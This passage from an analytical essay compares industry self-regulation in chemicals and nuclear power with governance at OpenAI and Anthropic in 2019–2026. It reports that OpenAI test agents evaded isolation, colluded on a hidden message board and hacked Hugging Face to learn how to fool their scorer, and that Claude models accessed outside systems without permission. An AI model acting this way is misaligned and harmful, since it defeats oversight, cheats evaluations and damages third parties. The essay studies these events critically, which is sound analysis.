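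This is the best evidence in Responsible Care's favour, and it fits the theory of shared reputation, because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while a slow rise in one plant's emissions probably doesn't. Both estimates point in the same direction, but they differ enough to leave the size of the effect uncertain.

The association responded to criticism by replacing its codes with a new management system and, from 2005, making outside certification compulsory. King considers impartial checking necessary for successful self-regulation, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions.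 *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Serious accidents are rare enough that the accident study could have missed a modest benefit. The emissions result is harder to explain this way, because emissions can be measured every year.

Certification may have failed because it brought in outside auditors but no penalties. King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can also impose penalties. A company has little reason to cut emissions if an auditor confirms only that it has a management system and nothing happens when emissions stay high. The management systems of Performance Track's members were audited too.

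### Why the utilities had more success

Both industries tried to shame their weaker companies in front of the others. The chemical association considered this its most effective form of pressure, but its executives were discussing reports that companies had written about themselves, which made it hard to embarrass a manager who had rated his own work highly. Nuclear executives had ratings from a team that had been inside the plant.

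The two industries also disciplined their members differently. A utility with a bad rating could face higher insurance costs, and INPO could call its board or, as a last resort, turn to the NRC. Chemical companies had regulators too, but their association did not use them to discipline members. Its only formal threat was expulsion, which it never carried out.

INPO also avoids one conflict of interest, because it is not allowed to lobby for nuclear power. The chemical association was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it still did so while running Responsible Care. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found the same conflict at the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote drilling safety standards and lobbied against government ones. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected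 the "lowest common denominator", a danger the proposed AI standards body would also have to avoid.

Some of INPO's advantages would be hard for another industry to copy. In 2010 it had 26 members, few enough for every chief executive to know the others, and it covered every American reactor. Responsible Care covered only about a third of chemical facilities, so non-members could benefit from any improvement in the industry's reputation without contributing to it. Regulation also limited competition between utilities, so a utility that told the others about a faulty valve lost little competitive advantage. Chemical companies compete for customers, and antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

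## OpenAI: a non-profit mission as a reason for trust

Nuclear utilities and chemical manufacturers argued that they would be careful because accidents cost them money. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at first argued that people could trust it with a dangerous technology because it was not trying to make money. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would share its research with everyone. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders had thought a charity would best serve their mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

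In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that its main duty was to humanity and promised that if another careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. Few companies have made such a promise. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, so outsiders could not tell from the charter whether the promise had come due. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), by a coalition that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable duties, asked the company to confirm that it still stood by the clause and to describe how it had prepared to act on it.

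### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. It published a small version but withheld the largest because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. No law required this. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, while others were glad that a laboratory had considered whether to publish at all.

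This was full self-governance, but outsiders could check OpenAI's judgement unusually well. The company had described its method, and in August 2019 two young computer scientists from Brown University built and released their own copy of the full model. But when OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method, citing competition as one reason.

OpenAI's decision to delay the full release of GPT-2 by nine months is good evidence that the company took misuse seriously in 2019. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do later, because GPT-2 was not a product and the delay did the company little harm.

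### A board that could dismiss the chief executive

Training larger models took more money than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. OpenAI capped Microsoft's profits at 100 times its initial investment and gave it no seat on the non-profit's board. But an investor who can make $100 billion from $1 billion has almost as much reason to want rapid growth as one with no cap.

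The board was the more serious safeguard. It controlled the subsidiary, its directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive. This was meant to work even if a founder's character changed. But the board was part of OpenAI, not an external overseer, and its members depended on executives for most of their information.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no details. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

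Two of those directors, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI's unusual structure would let it govern itself. They now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to start regulating. In a podcast that month, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

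OpenAI gives a different account. It hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the old board had acted within its discretion but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in *The Economist* that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims and had found Altman forthcoming.

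If WilmerHale was right, the episode was not a simple contest between safety and profit. The directors also hurt their cause by explaining so little, because employees had few reasons to weigh against their jobs and shares. But Toner and McCauley's conclusion does not depend on why they dismissed Altman. A board that supervises dangerous work needs accurate information and the power to enforce its decisions. Whether the directors had accurate information is disputed, but staff and investors were able to reverse their decision. They could have reversed a dismissal over safety in the same way. A board with a clearer public case might have won, but it would still have needed employees to act against their own financial interests.

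The reversal happened in public, but outsiders could not judge whether the board had been right because they had only OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's findings and the recollections of people who had taken sides.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* magazine, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

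The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's computing power tripled every year, that amount would be less than 1% of the total after three years.

Outsiders could not have checked any of this, since OpenAI does not publish how it allocates its computing power. They had to rely on former employees, who had a strong reason to keep quiet. The news site Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. Altman apologised, and the company released former employees from the promise. But for years, outsiders who were reassured by how rarely former staff complained would have been misled.

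### A safety framework with a blank page

OpenAI published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. When it revised the framework in April 2025, it promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided it first confirmed that the risks had changed and said publicly what it was doing. There is a reasonable case for this, because one company's restraint achieves less once a similar model is available elsewhere. But it also lets the least careful company in the industry lower OpenAI's standard.

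That change was public, and campaigners made good use of what OpenAI published. In May 2026 the company issued a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. The Not For Private Gain coalition compared it with the older one. The older framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" level of danger, and it covers models that only OpenAI's staff use. The coalition found no such duty in the newer framework, which mostly applies to models released to customers. OpenAI can be penalised under California law for breaking the newer, weaker framework.

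A watchdog group also accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law by releasing a model called GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported the accusation and the company's denial.

The Preparedness Framework did not specify any safeguards for models at the critical level. OpenAI planned to add them before it had such a model. Outsiders had been able to see this gap since April 2025, but only OpenAI could know how soon one of its models would reach that level. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached it in cybersecurity. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

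### What the attorneys general required

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reported that Altman's dismissal and return prompted OpenAI to seek a new structure. According to Not For Private Gain, under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, an ordinary company would have developed the AI, and a separate non-profit would have done philanthropy with no explicit role in safety.

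OpenAI's charitable status then proved useful in a way its founders may not have intended, because it allowed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to obstruct the plan. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's intended beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". After the two attorneys general intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control. The new company would be a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests besides those of its shareholders.

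In October 2025 both officials let the restructuring go ahead. Their conditions appear in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the company:

- The non-profit appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
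- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business, and within a year at least one other director must also serve only the non-profit.
- The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter.

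Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A little evidence has since emerged from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, in which the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. The public still doesn't know which models these were or what was wrong with them.

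The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had their own staff. That month OpenAI added Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, as the second director to serve only the non-profit. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, the other nine of the non-profit's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business, so they are supposed to supervise themselves.

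California's officials had considerable legal power but little independent knowledge, and they stated in the memorandum that they were "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had told them. They may hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review major corporate changes such as a sale of control. The memorandum gives them no right to inspect a safety test.

A scholar of non-profit accountability, writing in The Conversation, noticed a warning sign in the OpenAI charity's tax return for 2024, which had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. A change of wording proves little about how a company behaves, but the scholar could spot this one without OpenAI's help because most American charities must file such returns every year.

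### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran the models as agents, which work through long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test and meant to keep them off the internet, but they gained access to it and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

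Two employees of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

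Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the problems, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring system to reject such answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. A few agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

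The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored passwords and other secrets.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May one team noticed an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to agents using the board, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI's engineers repaired it, closed the security holes they knew about and resumed testing, much as the CDC had corrected one fault at a time after its early anthrax and botulism incidents. The agents had a new message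 board by 8 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. The company also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and was using it on much of its other work. It had not switched the software on for these tests, even though it had deliberately lowered the other safeguards and asked the models to hack. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

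Outsiders had almost no chance of seeing the early signs, which were in OpenAI's internal records. They could see the attack itself, but Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible when it announced the attack on 16 July, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI found the evidence against its own agents on 20 July and admitted responsibility the next day.

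That admission counts in OpenAI's favour. Nobody knows whether Hugging Face would have traced the attack to OpenAI, and a company concerned only with its image might have waited to find out. OpenAI also invited METR to investigate, gave its investigators about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and thought, and brought them back twice when they asked for more.

METR had less freedom than a government inspector would have had. It took no fee, but OpenAI chose which dates it could examine and could remove anything confidential from its report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Its investigators also admitted that they sometimes chose their wording partly with the risk in mind that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting them. Their remit covered how the agents behaved, but not OpenAI's own investigation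 or its plans for improvement, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI to explain why staff let the tests continue.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and accepted that it should have acted on some of the early signs. It paused some training, delayed Astra and made monitoring compulsory for tests in which its most capable models can use tools. When a severe alert goes off, staff must now pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, whoever was on call on 27 June would have had to justify letting the test continue. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest training run in late August.

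In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. By September, the company had not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about the warnings in May and June. The attorneys general had secured the committee's power to halt a release, but these models were still in testing, and OpenAI never meant to release the most troublesome one.

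### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, whose restructuring he had approved a year earlier. He alleges that it "misled and endangered the public" by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state argues that this broke California's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and created a public nuisance. Bonta blames a culture of putting growth ahead of safety and calls the break-in a predictable result of it.

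California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but the public would not have known the figure without the state's investigation. California also accuses the company of obstructing that investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns.

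OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he points to the reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, and says it will keep working with Bonta's office. He is right that other laboratories have the problem, since Anthropic and Meta have both found that their models broke into outside systems. The comparison may persuade a judge that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it does not answer the charge that the company misled the public about its safeguards. If every leading laboratory has lost control of its agents, the case for letting laboratories supervise themselves is also weaker.

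The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit whose control of the business was supposed to protect the public. The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would pay $200,000. The foundation owns about a quarter of the business, a stake that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. A court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the fines. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

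## Anthropic: a reputation for safety and a changing safety policy

In late 2020 several OpenAI employees left to start a competitor, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its founders claimed to be even more concerned about safety than OpenAI was, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, but they still set out to build the technology that worried them.

### Why a worried company would build AI

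Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the danger of AI depends on how carefully companies train, test and hold back their models. A careful company at the frontier can publish safety methods for others to copy and show that responsible practices are possible. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he reports, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states.

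Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each run a 2% risk of causing a disaster in a given year, about 8% in total, and a more careful company joins them with a risk of 1%. If its example lowers the others' risk to 1.5% each, the total falls to about 7%. If the extra competition makes them hurry and raises their risk to 2.25% each, the total rises to about 10%. Anthropic's reputation for care is evidence about its own risk, but the argument for its existence depends on how it affects the risk from other developers.

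There is some evidence that Anthropic has had a good effect. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of it publishing its own in 2023, and that California and New York later began to require such documents. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much Anthropic's presence has sped up its competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, which is not worth it if even the safest company is not safe enough.

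### Who can overrule the founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form does not make directors answerable to the public. To address this, it created a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. One of them is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, who was appointed in January 2026. Advisers who worked on the design wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the company saw the Trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

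The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. In late 2023 it chose one of five directors, and it can now choose a majority. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it could replace directors who refused to do so.

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Under the structure in its October filing, the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many shares the public buys, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They also have the largest say in electing the directors the Trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he considers a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

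Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its rules on independent directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on its nominations and governance committee. The Trust was intended to restrain the founders, but it has also allowed one of them to hold a seat that the usual rules would have denied her.

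OpenAI's staff, many of whom had shares to sell, helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal when the company was valued at about $86 billion. Anthropic expected to be worth $1.5 trillion when it went public, so its trustees would face far more people with far more to lose. The trustees own no shares in the company, which should help them resist that pressure. They would also need good information, and Anthropic's safety policy has required the company to brief them regularly only since April 2026.

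### Promises made and revised, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published that policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It was the first company to publish a document of this kind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model gained dangerous abilities, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises the original as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones for later, when it expected to understand the dangers better.

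One purpose of the policy was to pressure Anthropic. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who developed the idea with the evaluation organisation METR in 2023, calls such policies "forcing functions", because staff who cannot launch a model until a safeguard is ready have good reason to finish the safeguard. This seems to have worked for level 3. To meet it, Anthropic built software that blocks material useful for making chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the safeguards in May 2025.

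Anthropic first rewrote the policy in October 2024, in the name of flexibility. It added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also relaxed several promises:

- The longest gap between full rounds of testing grew from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led teams to rush.
- A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically, only further checks.
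- Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a written argument that a model was far from the dangerous level, because the best tests kept changing.

The company also admitted that it had not fully complied with the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and outsiders know about them because Anthropic (2026) lists them on its website. The lapses were small, and the company deserves credit for admitting them. But because Anthropic writes its own rules, it was able to respond to the missed deadline by doubling the time allowed.

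In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying that the promise added needless complexity. The policy's changelog records the decision, but the summary on Anthropic's website mentions only a new promise to re-examine the thresholds from time to time.

Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for level 3. The standard already exempted Anthropic from defending against highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and the revision extended that exemption to every sophisticated insider. The company reasoned that people were more likely to misuse a model by tricking the public version than by getting one of a few employees to steal it. That may be right, but Anthropic made the standard easier to meet in the same month that it began applying it.

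### The 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was finding it harder to rule out that its models could automate much of its AI research. It judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that level of capability, but still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its entire safety policy.

The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are stricter, and the company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but the goals are not binding and the company grades its own progress. It has dropped its original promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did.

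Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its safety policy. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, and by the time slower laboratory trials had finished, it had released more powerful models. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. The strictest security measures might be impossible for a single company, and the research organisation RAND thought that the highest level of security would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It could have written easy definitions of the higher safety levels and met them, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

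GovAI, which studies AI governance, thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it would not follow. GovAI also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are fair, but a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company. By its own account, Anthropic withdrew its promise before its models reached the higher levels, so nobody will find out whether it would have kept it.

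Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models under two conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. Amodei has said that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first condition may seldom hold. The second fails if even one competitor with such a model cannot make the argument. A revision in April made explicit that Anthropic may still choose to pause. OpenAI gave itself similar flexibility when it revised its framework in 2025.

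The new policy does give outsiders more information. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and acknowledge when it considers those risks significant. It must show the full report to at least 200 employees. It may not use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, as OpenAI's contracts once could. In April the Trust gained the right to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising the full report to all its regularly cleared staff, because some of the information had become too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely.

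Unless the Trust asks for an outside review, one is required only when a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the published report omits important information. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

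The threshold for automated research is hard to apply, and Anthropic decides whether it has been crossed. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or could plausibly help double the pace of AI progress. For example, if more computing power and better methods normally made training nine times as effective over a year, a doubled pace would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI is speeding up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

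### The case that Anthropic is untrustworthy

In November 2025, before the largest of these changes, Mikhail Samin argued that outsiders should not trust Anthropic unless its governance changed. He pointed to its shifting commitments, its lobbying on AI laws and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which nobody had seen tested. He asked people considering non-safety-research jobs at Anthropic to weigh this evidence and asked existing staff to press for stronger governance.

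Critics of his essay replied that "untrustworthy" means little without a standard, such as how other AI companies behave, and that someone running a laboratory sometimes has to change their mind. Changing one's mind is different from deceiving people, and Anthropic published its reasons for most of its revisions. But withdrawing the 2023 promise honestly did not help anyone who had relied on it. Although motive matters for judging Amodei's character, the record of revisions is better evidence of whether Anthropic will keep a promise when doing so is difficult. The policy rewrite three months later fitted Samin's argument.

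His complaint about lobbying is harder to assess because Anthropic's position has changed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that binding rules drafted in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that mainly require companies to disclose what they do. The argument is reasonable, but it also serves Anthropic's interests, since the company would have had to obey the stricter rules.

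Defenders also say that Anthropic's staff are a check on it, since some of them left OpenAI in protest and could leave again. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* gives this some support, crediting the resignation of an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, with helping to bring safety concerns into the mainstream in 2026. But most of the company's roughly 5,300 employees never left OpenAI in protest, and the founders who left now hold a majority of the ordinary votes. The Trust can appoint most of the board, which answers the claim that it is merely decorative. Samin's point that the Trust is untested is harder to answer, because no one can see what would happen if the trustees opposed the founders until they do.

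### A restricted model, four intrusions and a delay

Both sides can cite Anthropic's conduct in 2026. In April it restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking, giving access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI gave up little by holding back GPT-2, but Mythos could have earned a great deal of money, so restricting it is better evidence of care. The restriction also advertised how powerful the model was. The research group Epoch AI concluded in June that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

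Anthropic has also disclosed four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without permission. In September Amodei described them as similar to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face but less severe, and wrote that every leading developer should act as though that break-in had happened to it. Anthropic's reputation for safety did not prevent these incidents, although the company did disclose them.

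On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by then. For a company three months ahead of its nearest competitor, six weeks is almost half the lead. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. This pause was probably a smaller sacrifice at first because, as the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month.

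### Asking for a regulator

Amodei published three essays on regulation in 2026 and asked for more in each than in the one before. In June he called for a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The FAA is an ambiguous precedent, because it let Boeing's employees do most of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Amodei would instead give the testing to a government agency, or to private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

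In September he wrote that companies had to slow down, citing the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing role in building AI. He committed Anthropic to letting outside assessors work inside the company, and called for coordination among democratic countries and eventually with China. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto.

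In the November essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build a more advanced one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait (Parekh, 2026), less than a quarter of the minimum he proposed. He described letting AI build its successors without human involvement as "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Yet according to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's October filing, the company has made this kind of self-improvement the core of its business plan and warned investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

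Amodei also wrote, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". An honest company and a dishonest one could both write that sentence, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's character, but it is better evidence that outside oversight is worthwhile. Amodei knows what happens inside a leading laboratory, and his company would have to pay for the testing and accept the delays. When someone in that position asks for inspectors, his competitors have a harder time arguing that inspectors would add nothing.

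However, a general slowdown could also serve some of Amodei's interests by helping the leading company stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may also be acting as a cartel, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

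Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made the related charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. He argued that companies that can afford many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out, and that Amodei had said nothing about how to keep regulators honest. The worry about cost is sound. Suppose that complying with the law costs $50 million a year. That would be half the revenue of a newcomer earning $100 million a year, but less than a thousandth of the annual revenue of Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

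But a company that mainly wanted protection would want a weak federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. Lawmakers could reduce the danger of capture by writing the standards themselves and applying the costly requirements only to the most powerful models. A newcomer would still face large costs on reaching the frontier, though perhaps by then it could afford them.

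Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that people cannot control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. He believes companies can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Like OpenAI's promise to help a rival that was close to building AGI, this promise takes effect only when the company itself decides its condition has been met. thezvi complains that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would notice it was wrong. Under the law Amodei proposed in June, the government could block the release of a dangerous model even if Anthropic still believed the model was safe.

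## What AI companies promised governments, and what they did

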